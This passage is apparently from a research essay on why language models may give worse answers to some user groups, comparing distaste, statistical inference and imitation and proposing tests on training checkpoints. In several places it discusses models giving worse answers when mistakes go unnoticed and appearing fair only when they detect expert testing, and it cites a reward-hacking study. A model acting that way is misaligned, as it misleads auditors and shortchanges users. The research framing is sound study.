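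Across four models and 19 kinds of request, this bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in the finished model than in the version just before reinforcement learning. For example, when asked "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa that it was a ratio of adults to infants, and told one named Anthony that it had to do with chromosomes. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

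In this example, training improved both users' answers and removed the difference between them. But this is only one example, and the systematic comparison before and after training covered stereotypes, not accuracy. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of the finished GPT-4o mini's answers. Other safety measures may also have contributed to the fall in stereotypes. A name reveals much less about a user than a biography does, so the result may not apply to someone like the villager.

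Preference training also seems to reduce imitation of the user's style. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten open model families through each stage of training, using requests that said the same thing in different varieties of English. Before fine-tuning, the difference in British spelling between OLMo 2 7B's replies was 17% as large as the difference between the requests. This fell to 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 6% after preference training. Preference training reduced matching of British spelling in nine of the ten families, and of informal English in all ten. If imitation causes poor answers to simply worded questions, preference training may weaken the effect.

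But the same training can favour some users' varieties of English over others. Kou and colleagues compared the probability of a reply that matched the user's variety with the probability of a standard reply, before and after each stage of training. After adjusting for length and for how likely each reply already was, they found that preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten model families. The average difference was small, about 0.02 nats per token, and supervised fine-tuning had a similar effect. This difference is in style, so users of the less favoured varieties could still get equally accurate answers.

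### Accuracy across varieties of English

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) contains the only one of these before-and-after comparisons that measured accuracy. The comparison used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. A model read each transcript up to just before the correct guess, then had to guess the word.

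Pretrained models guessed correctly about 5% or 8% of the time, with a gap of about 1 percentage point between American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. After fine-tuning and preference training, the gap grew to as much as 17.1 points. The table shows how much supervised fine-tuning alone raised accuracy in two models built on Mistral 7B.

| Model after supervised fine-tuning | American speakers | Nigerian speakers | Indian speakers |
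|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Every group gained, but American speakers gained most, much as in the earlier example where unequal rewards improved answers at different rates. However, most of the gap opened before preference training. Preference training produced a significant gain for American speakers when it turned Mistral SFT into Zephyr, but no significant changes when it turned OpenChat into Starling.

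The pretrained models could barely play the game, so a gap could hardly have shown up in their scores. Fine-tuning may have revealed an existing advantage in understanding American speakers rather than created one. The model was reading other people's conversations, so misreading them explains the result at least as well as a guess about the user does. The preference data for both Zephyr and Starling came from GPT-4's judgements, so the comparison provides little evidence about human raters.

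Preference training reduced stereotypes about users and imitation of their style, left covert dialect prejudice mostly unchanged, and had mixed effects on bias about other people. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the measured gap in accuracy between varieties of English. If the incentive argument is right, the gap in answer quality should widen during preference training. The only sign of this is the gain for American speakers in Zephyr, which is weak support, but none of these studies tracked the accuracy of answers to users with different biographies.

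### An experiment that could attribute a gap

Researchers could start with a family of models whose developer has released a checkpoint from every training stage, such as OLMo 3 or Tülu 3. They would look for a gap in the finished model, since without one there would be nothing to trace. They would then give every checkpoint the same questions with different cues about the user, including biographies and dialect in an earlier message. They would need to count wrong answers, incomplete answers and refusals separately, because the four explanations predict different mixtures of them.

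Pretrained models often fail to answer in a usable form. Yahia and colleagues found that early checkpoints did so even after five worked examples. For these models, researchers could compare the probabilities of a good and a bad answer instead of asking for a reply. This would also make it possible to estimate what each stage rewarded. Taking logarithms of the ideal solution for preference training gives

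$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} = \beta\, r(x,y) - \log Z(x)$$

Subtracting the value for a bad answer from the value for a good one cancels the last term and leaves β times the reward for quality. Repeating this with a different group cue and subtracting one result from the other gives β*D*, where *D* is the difference in the reward for quality between the two cues. No study has yet measured *D* in reward models.

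In the running example, training with β at 2 raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 88% for one group and from 60% to 69% for another. The log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. The difference between these rises is β*D*, which is 1.2, so *D* is 0.6. Kou and colleagues used a similar calculation for style. They warn that it shows what a training stage favoured but not why. In one large model, their result changed sign after they adjusted for how likely the replies already were.

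The test would need many questions. If a model gets about 85% right and the four sets of answers are independent, the measured change in the gap from one stage to another has a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points with 1,000 questions. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 4,900 questions. Using the same questions at each stage should help, because much of the chance variation would cancel.

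If a gap clearly widened during preference training, the cause could still be the choice of prompts or the training method rather than raters' judgements. To find out, researchers could repeat that training from the same fine-tuned checkpoint with four versions of the comparisons.

| Version of the comparisons | What the incentive argument predicts |
|---|---|
| Original | The gap widens, if these comparisons caused it |
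| Group cues shuffled at random between prompts | The gap does not widen |
| Some choices reversed, only for one group's prompts | That group falls behind |
| The same number reversed, spread over all prompts | Everyone's answers improve slightly less |

The first two runs would test whether the original comparisons created the gap, and the last two would test whether unequal feedback can create one at all. If raters pick the good answer 69% of the time, reversing a random 37% of their choices would lower this to 55%, as in the running example.

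Kou and colleagues have done a similar experiment on style. They repeated preference training on OLMo 2 1B with extra comparisons that favoured replies in African American English or Singlish, alongside control runs with the same number of standard comparisons. When the extra comparisons made up 14% of the data or less, they had no measurable effect on dialect features outside the training examples. At 33%, they increased matching in all four runs, by between 0.023 and 0.090 on a scale where 1 means full matching. Because the effect varied this much between runs, a test of answer quality would also need several runs of each version.

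Those results also raise a doubt about the incentive argument. Less than 1% of the prompts in two public preference datasets contained recognisable dialect, which may be too little to teach a model to treat dialect speakers differently. However, a model has to learn a new behaviour to write in a dialect, while a quality gap only requires it to improve more slowly for some users.

An experiment on open models would still not explain Claude 3 Opus's refusals. Only Anthropic could compare that model's intermediate checkpoints, because they are not public.

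## Tests that separate distaste from inference

Tracing a gap in answer quality to one stage of training would not show whether it came from dislike of a group or from a guess about its members. Economists have tried for decades to tell the two apart in human decisions, usually assuming that people's beliefs about groups are correct, and the problem is much harder without that assumption.

### Why false beliefs can look like dislike

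Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, set out the difficulty in a version of Phelps's model. An employer sees a worker's group *g* and test score, and hires anyone whose expected productivity reaches a standard *u*. The employer believes that productivity in the group has an average of μ and a precision of τ, and that the score has a precision of η, where precision is one divided by the variance. The lowest score at which the employer hires a member of the group is

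$$s_g = \left(1 + \frac{\tau_g}{\eta_g}\right)u_g - \frac{\tau_g}{\eta_g}\,\mu_g$$

An employer who dislikes a group sets a higher standard, *u*, for it, and one who thinks its members are less productive assigns it a lower believed average, μ. Either raises the score that members of the group need. Suppose τ is 0.5 and η is 2 for both groups. If *u* is 6 and μ is 5 for the first group, its workers need a score of 6.25. The three employers in the table all require 6.75 from the second group.

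| Employer | Standard for the second group | Believed average of the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the group | 6.4 | 5 |
| Thinks the group less productive | 6 | 3 |
| Does some of both | 6.3 | 4.5 |

Bohren and colleagues call the set of all such combinations an isodiscrimination curve. Sending employers identical CVs under different names can show which curve an employer is on, but not where on the curve. Most audits of language models have the same design and limit. Törnberg, for example, concludes that no single developer's training methods explain the bias against African American English, which still leaves several possible causes.

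Researchers often try to separate distaste from inference by measuring how productive the groups really are. If the second group's true average is 4.5, a researcher who assumes that the employer knows this will infer a standard of 6.3 and conclude that the employer is mildly prejudiced. But the employer in the second row has no prejudice and wrongly believes that the average is 3.

Few economists have allowed for the possibility that discrimination rests on inaccurate beliefs. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination that ten economics journals published between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 49 tested whether discrimination came from dislike or inference, but only 7 of the 105 (6.7%) tested whether beliefs were accurate.

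For their own experiment, they had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 maths questions, then recruited 577 others to act as employers. Each employer saw profiles of 20 workers and named the highest wage they would pay each one. The profiles gave the worker's age, gender and country, along with trivia such as a favourite film. An employer who hired a worker earned one cent for each of that worker's correct answers. Employers then estimated how well each group had done.

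| Comparison | Difference in wage offers, in cents | Difference in correct answers | Difference that employers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indians minus Americans | +2.14 | −0.65 | +2.72 |
| Men minus women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |

Employers offered Indians higher wages than Americans, although Americans had done slightly better. The employers wrongly expected Indians to do better, and the lead they expected was more than enough to explain the higher offers. Someone who assumed that the employers' beliefs were correct would conclude that they were prejudiced against Americans. Employers also underestimated men's lead over women in correct answers. Men's lead in wages was much smaller than their actual lead in correct answers, so the same assumption would suggest prejudice against men.

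Bohren and colleagues then told employers the true averages and asked for ten more offers. The premium for Indians fell by half, to 1.07 cents. This suggests that much of the premium came from honest mistakes, since employers who were using their beliefs to cover for dislike would have had little reason to change their offers. The gap between men and women, however, grew to about 1.7 cents. The researchers did not measure beliefs again, and some employers may have changed their offers to please them.

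### Raters, reward models and trained models

In hiring, the same person holds the beliefs, feels any dislike and makes the decision. Preference training splits these roles among a rater, a reward model and a trained model, and a motive at one stage may not be detectable at the next.

Suppose two raters judge pairs of answers to one group's questions. The first does her best but can check only 10% of pairs, and guesses on the rest. The second can check 38%, but despises the group and picks at random, without reading, for about three-quarters of its questions. Both pick the good answer about 55% of the time, so both produce a reward for quality of 0.2. In the running example, training on either rater's choices leads to a model that answers 69% of the group's questions correctly. Nothing in the two models' behaviour would reveal which one had learned from the rater who despises the group.

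Researchers can test raters' motives much as Bohren and colleagues did. They could give raters a verified answer to each question. If the first rater then did as well on this group's questions as on everyone else's, her difficulty was in checking answers. If the second rater still did worse on this group's questions, the cause was something other than difficulty checking. It might be contempt, or it might be a belief that the asker needed little detail.

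A reward model gains and loses nothing from its scores, so it is hard to say what dislike would mean for it. But its scores can be wrong in a way that resembles inaccurate statistical discrimination. Suppose raters pick the good answer 69% of the time for every group, but the reward model was trained on few comparisons for one group and learned a quality reward of 0.5 for that group and 0.8 for the others. If raters actually picked the good answer less often for that group, the lower reward could be accurate.

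In a trained model, distaste can only describe behaviour. That behaviour can outlast the incentive that produced it, because the model receives no rewards after training ends. If it learned to give worse answers to speakers of one dialect because raters seldom noticed, it may keep doing so even with users who do notice. An incentive of the kind Phelps described would then have produced behaviour that looks like the prejudice Becker described. Tests on a finished model can show what its behaviour responds to now, but not how that behaviour began.

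### Adding information about the user

An employer who relies on group membership only because it lacks information should rely on it less when it learns more about the individual. In the formula, seeing several independent test scores multiplies η by the number of scores. The table shows how much more the first two employers in the earlier example would then demand from the second group than from the first.

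| Number of test scores | Extra demanded by the employer who dislikes the group | Extra demanded by the employer with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 0 |

Bohren and colleagues prove that comparing two amounts of information is enough to identify the employer's standards, though not which of its beliefs differ between the groups. The extra information has to be of the same kind as the information the employer already has. If an employer thinks that education is a better guide to one group's skill and test scores are a better guide to the other's, adding a test score to a CV could widen or narrow the gap regardless of the employer's tastes.

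More information about workers can also lower a group's pay. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, divide the effect of information on average pay into two parts. The first, better matching of workers to tasks, never reduces pay. The second, correcting misperceptions, raises pay for groups that employers had underrated and lowers it for groups they had overrated. A pay gap that widens when employers know more is therefore not evidence of dislike.

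Researchers testing a language model could add relevant expertise to the user's biography. For example, they could say that the villager trained as a nurse, then ask the question about ovulation again. If the model had refused because it predicted that an answer would mislead the villager, it should now answer more often. Researchers would need to make the same addition to the neuroscientist's prompt.

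The added sentence also changes the villager's level of education. If the model's distaste were for people with little schooling, a nursing qualification might remove the disliked trait, and the gap would close even though distaste had caused it. Dialect or nationality would make a cleaner test, since a nursing qualification changes neither. Users could also demonstrate expertise by answering medical questions correctly earlier in the conversation. Researchers could then vary the number of correct answers to give the model more or less of the same kind of information.

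*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) comes closest to this test. The researchers gave three small open-weight models 100 questions for each of 20 occupations. The user stated a trait such as race, gender or income, and in some prompts also claimed to work in the relevant occupation. To measure each model's estimate of the user's expertise, the researchers compared its activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for sentences typical of a novice. They used the difference as a direction for expertise and scored each prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

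When the user's occupation was not given, the scores varied between groups, but not always in line with stereotypes. Gemma-2-9B, for example, had high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Adding the occupation generally reduced the differences in the other two models, as the inference explanation predicts, but often increased them in Gemma-2-9B. The reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly changed with race or gender.

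Fuentes and Mueller did not grade the answers for accuracy, and reading level is a poor substitute. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models expert-level questions with and without a statement that the user had a disability. When the disability was mentioned, physics answers lost more technical content than answers in any other subject, but their reading level fell less than in most subjects. One model answered a blind user's question about the Higgs boson by describing ripples in an invisible medium and left out nearly all the equations, although screen readers can read properly formatted mathematics.

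Upadhyay and colleagues decline to say why the models gave disabled users less content. Accurate inference is an unlikely explanation, because blindness is not evidence that someone knows less physics. The measured loss of content was almost the same for cognitive disabilities as for sensory and motor ones, which suggests that the models responded to the disclosure of any disability. A false belief about disabled people could explain this, but so could imitation of how others write to them, or raters who preferred simplified answers. Some of the measured loss is also ordinary variation between answers, because the main components of the index cannot fall below zero.

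Grading also has to allow for tailoring, which can make answers differ between users without making them worse. In a test of *ExPerT* (2026), a system that estimates users' expertise, people were generally more satisfied with answers fitted to their level. Questions used to compare groups should therefore have one right answer, or a list of steps that every complete answer must include.

An existing experiment could provide a first result. Gemini wrote programs for junior and senior developers from three countries, and hidden tests measured the quality of the programs. The data could show whether the differences between nationalities were smaller for senior developers, although almost all the differences in that study were small enough to be due to chance.

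### Saying that an expert will check

Researchers could instead keep the description of the user the same and add that a specialist will check the answer. If the model gives worse answers when nobody will notice the mistakes, this should narrow the gap in answer quality. They should specify in the prompt that the check happens after the user has read the answer, because a check beforehand would also protect the user and so give an overcautious model a reason to answer.

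Mentioning an expert can affect a model in other ways. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that models are more likely to follow a suggested answer when it comes from a more expert source. Misleading suggestions on medical questions lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 2 percentage points when they came from the least expert source and by 36 when they came from the most expert. The prompt must therefore not hint at what the specialist thinks, and a control prompt should mention someone who will check only the spelling.

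The figures in this table are invented.

| Added to the prompt | Correct for the neuroscientist | Correct for the villager | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 75% | 10 |
| Someone will check the spelling | 86% | 78% | 8 |
| A specialist will check the facts | 87% | 83% | 4 |

The specialist closes 6 points of the gap and a spelling check closes 2, so only about 4 points can come from the prospect that someone will notice factual mistakes. If each percentage came from 1,000 separate questions, the margin of error on those 4 points would be about 4.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With 5,000 questions, the margin would be about 2 points.

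If the effect held up, it would show that part of the gap depends on whether the answer is expected to be checked. A general increase in care could help the villager more because the villager's answers have more room to improve. But that would not explain the effect well, because the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 0.32 for the villager and only 0.09 for the neuroscientist between the spelling check and the fact check.

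It would not show that the remaining 4 points are due to distaste. The model may only partly believe the sentence, or may be imitating the replies that people like the villager get online. It also would not rule out distaste as a cause of the part of the gap that closed. Becker's employer would give up 5 dollars an hour to avoid a worker he disliked, but would hire that worker if refusing cost him 10 dollars. Similarly, a check gives the model a stronger reason to avoid a bad answer, so a model with a mild distaste might also improve.

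Nobody seems to have published this test. A positive result would also matter for audits, because a model that answers better when it predicts that an expert will check the answer might appear fair whenever it detects that experts are testing it.

### Watching whether reliance on the group fades

Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, examined what happens as employers get to know their workers. They used a survey of young Americans that includes scores on a military aptitude test, which employers do not see. Williams (2015), in *Discrimination and learning*, explains that employers who use schooling as a proxy for ability should rely on it most at the start of a career. Later, wages should depend less on schooling and more on the ability that the test measures.

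The results for schooling fitted this prediction, but those for race did not. Among men with the same schooling and test scores, the wage gap between Black and white workers was almost zero at the start of their careers and grew to about 12% after ten years. Employers who made full use of race as a proxy would have paid Black workers less from the start. One interpretation is that employers obeyed the law against using race this way, but Altonji and Pierret stress that other forms of discrimination could also explain why the gap grew. Their test assumes that all employers learn the same things about a worker, and that pay follows the worker's expected output rather than a long-term contract.

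Reliance on group membership can persist even when it comes from inference. In a model Onuchic describes, early differences between similar workers correct themselves if employers learn from good news, such as a success, but grow if employers learn from bad news, such as a serious mistake. Employers who stop hiring from a group after a few bad experiences may never see the evidence that would change their minds.

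A language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but it receives more evidence about the user with each message. Researchers could write conversations in which a user whose messages contain a group cue gradually shows knowledge of a subject, then ask the same test question after one, five or ten messages. If the gap in answer quality between groups faded, that would support inference as the explanation.

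A persistent gap would be harder to interpret. Some models in earlier experiments kept guessing a stereotyped identity after the user had stated a different one, so the model might just be slow to update its guess. Real conversations could also create a trap like the employer's, because a user who gets only simple answers has few chances to show that they could have followed a better one.

### Comparing outcomes at the margin

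Outcome tests compare what happened after decisions about different groups. If a bank holds one group to a stricter standard, the riskiest borrowers it accepts from that group should repay more often than the riskiest it accepts from other groups.

Average outcomes can make a lender look biased even when it applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 10%. In one group, half the borrowers have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk. In another, every borrower has an 8% risk. The first group defaults less often, 5% of the time compared with 8%, which makes it look as if the bank was stricter with that group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Even a difference between the riskiest borrowers in each group would not prove dislike, because the bank may wrongly believe that one group is riskier than it is.

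*Statistical Discrimination and the Distribution of Wages* tests for distaste using whole distributions of wages. Patterns that a general model of statistical discrimination cannot produce count as evidence of distaste. A first application to American data suggests distaste for Black men in several occupations. This evidence is less convincing if the model does not allow for false beliefs.

To test refusals, researchers could take questions that a language model answers about half the time for a given kind of user, and measure how often the answers it did give helped real readers from that group. If these answers helped 95% of readers like the villager but only 80% of readers like the neuroscientist, an answer would need a better chance of helping before the model gave it to the villager. Distaste or a false belief about what villagers understand could explain this difference, but accurate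 inference with the same standard for everyone could not.

For answer quality, researchers can use the reward itself as the outcome. They would have the original reward model score the answer the neuroscientist got as a reply to the villager. If it scored much higher than the answer the villager got, the model lost reward by answering the villager as it did, like the employer who forgoes 3 dollars an hour. If it scored hardly any higher, the worse answer barely reduced the model's reward, as we would expect if the incentive argument is right.

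Lost reward would still not prove distaste, because the penalty for moving away from the base policy also keeps a model below the maximum reward. To measure the loss, outside researchers would need access to the reward model, which developers seldom release.

### Invented groups and swapped feedback

Tests on real groups also pick up whatever models have read about those groups. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by inventing four groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). Models played a consultant who fills jobs in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, they chose among four applicants, one from each group, and learned immediately whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

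The models still sorted the groups into different kinds of work. Wu and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where every group gets an even mix of four kinds of job, to 2, where each group does only one kind. Random hiring scored 0.25 and human players 0.84, while the leading models averaged 1.39. The jobs each group got mostly varied from run to run, so the invented names probably didn't cause the sorting. Claude Sonnet 4's choices were more consistent between runs when it answered without reasoning first, so the names or the order of applicants may have influenced those choices somewhat.

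These results support inaccurate inference as the explanation. The groups had no history for a model to imitate and no reputation to dislike, and the models generalised from a few early successes. In another version, each group was best at one kind of job. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was best at a given kind of job, the models answered correctly 26% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and did no better after 80 rounds. In the main experiment, however, the groups were equally good, so sorting them did not worsen a model's results. A model could therefore have repeated whatever had worked without inferring anything about the other groups.

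Wu and colleagues also ran a kind of information test, in which the models resettled refugees. Adding each person's age and education reduced the sorting score by an average of 0.70. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape instead reduced it by 0.42. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from having other details to use, relevant or not.

The models in this study learned from examples in the prompt, and the groups were applicants rather than users. A swapped-groups experiment would apply the idea to preference training. Researchers would start with a fine-tuned model and questions with known answers, and state in each prompt that the user comes from one of two invented towns, Orvane or Telsk. Simulated raters would pick the good answer 69% of the time for users from Orvane and 55% for users from Telsk. After a first phase of training, the researchers would swap these rates and continue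 training.

Half the runs would start with the towns' rates swapped, in case one town's name has unintended associations. Control runs would use 62% for both towns.

With β at 2 and 60% correct answers at the start, the theory predicts 88% correct for Orvane and 69% for Telsk after the first phase. The figures should trade places after the second, if training lasts long enough and the penalty still refers to the original base policy. The other possible results would also be informative:

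- If no gap appeared, unequal feedback of this size would not be enough to create one in that model.
- If a gap appeared but did not reverse, the model would have kept a habit after the reason for it had gone, which is how inference could turn into something like distaste.
- If the control runs produced gaps as well, the model would be inventing differences, as in the hiring game.

Before the swap, researchers could also tell the model that a specialist will check the answer. Nothing in training would have linked that sentence to reward. If it narrowed the gap between the towns more than telling the model that someone will check the spelling, the model would have learned something about checking and not just a rule about Telsk.

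Two existing experiments could serve as templates. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training under a weak AI judge, which agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, and a strong one, which agreed 92% of the time. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained under the weak judge lost a quarter of its gains by the end of training, while the model trained under the strong judge kept improving.

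*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) has a model replace digits according to a rule. Its faulty checker tests only the last pair of digits, so some wrong answers get the same reward as correct ones. Researchers could use the weak judge or the faulty checker for one town and its better counterpart for the other. No published study appears to have done this. A positive result would show that unequal feedback can create a gap, but not that it created the gaps in existing models.

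### Steering expertise and group separately

Researchers can also leave the prompt unchanged and steer the model's activations. When Fuentes and Mueller steered Gemma-2-2B along their expertise direction in a hiring task, the share of applicants it recommended rose from 49.6% to 74.6%. Steering the other way lowered the share to 24.8%. A test of motive would also require steering along a direction for a group, which they did not do.

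The two directions may overlap, because a model may associate some groups with expertise. If *e* is the expertise direction, with length 1, and *v* is the direction for a group, researchers can remove the overlap by calculating

$$v_{\perp} = v - (v \cdot e)\,e$$

If steering along *e* changes the accuracy of answers but steering along *v*<sub>⊥</sub> does not, the model probably uses the group as evidence of expertise. If steering along *v*<sub>⊥</sub> lowers accuracy, the model responds to the group in some other way, which could be distaste or imitation. Steering along a random vector of the same length would show how much steering lowers accuracy regardless of direction.

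Neither result would be conclusive, because a model may not use information in the place where researchers can read it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how models predict different groups' opinions, warns that simple steering, even at a location that represents the groups faithfully, can push predictions further from the truth.

### Checking whether a guess is right

To separate accurate from inaccurate inference, researchers need to know what the model predicts about a group and whether that prediction is correct. They could ask the model how likely users from each group are to notice a particular mistake, then show answers containing that mistake to people from those groups and count how many notice it. A model's replies do not always reveal its predictions about users, so a probe on its activations might work better.

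*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) makes a similar comparison for opinions. It measures how much a model's ratings change when the model is told to judge as a member of a group, and how much that group's own ratings differ from the average. Instruction-tuned models tended to raise their offensiveness ratings for a named group whether or not its members took more offence. Models without instruction tuning moved towards each group's actual judgements. This suggests that later training can introduce false beliefs about groups, though the study did not test how such beliefs affect answers to users.

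Researchers could also copy the last step of Bohren and colleagues' experiment by putting the true figures in the prompt. If the figures showed that speakers of two dialects notice mistakes equally often, a gap in answer quality based on a false belief that they differ should shrink.

### What each account predicts

The table compares the results we would expect from distaste, the two kinds of inference, and imitation of web text, which requires neither dislike nor a guess about the user.

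| Test | Distaste | Accurate inference | Inaccurate inference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User shows expertise | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks | Gap may shrink, if experts get better replies online |
| Expert will check | Gap stays, unless bad answers become too costly | Gap shrinks, if it came from unnoticed mistakes | Gap shrinks, if it came from unnoticed mistakes | Little change |
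| Prompt gives true facts about the group | Gap stays | Little change | Gap shrinks | Little change |
| Feedback on invented groups is swapped | No gap, because the groups are new | Gap follows the less reliable feedback | Gap outlasts the swap or appears without unequal feedback | No gap, because nobody has written about the groups |
| Expertise and group are steered separately | Group direction affects accuracy | Expertise direction affects accuracy | Expertise direction affects accuracy | Either may affect accuracy |

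Researchers have run parts of these tests on language models, but none has yet used them to explain a gap in the accuracy of answers to users. In *The Customer Is Always Right?*, Bunel, Tovar and Lefebvre (2026) applied the economists' distinction by asking 18 models to judge cases of discrimination in hiring. The models were far more willing than people to accept discrimination that catered to customers' dislike of a group. These judgments don't explain why the models might give some users worse answers.

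Distaste is the hardest explanation to establish because it mostly predicts that the gap will not change. The gap would also stay the same if the model ignored the added sentence or the researchers steered the wrong layer. The swapped-groups experiment could help by producing a model whose gap is known to come from unequal feedback. If a sentence about an expert check narrowed the gap in that model but not in another, distaste would become a more plausible explanation for the other model's gap.
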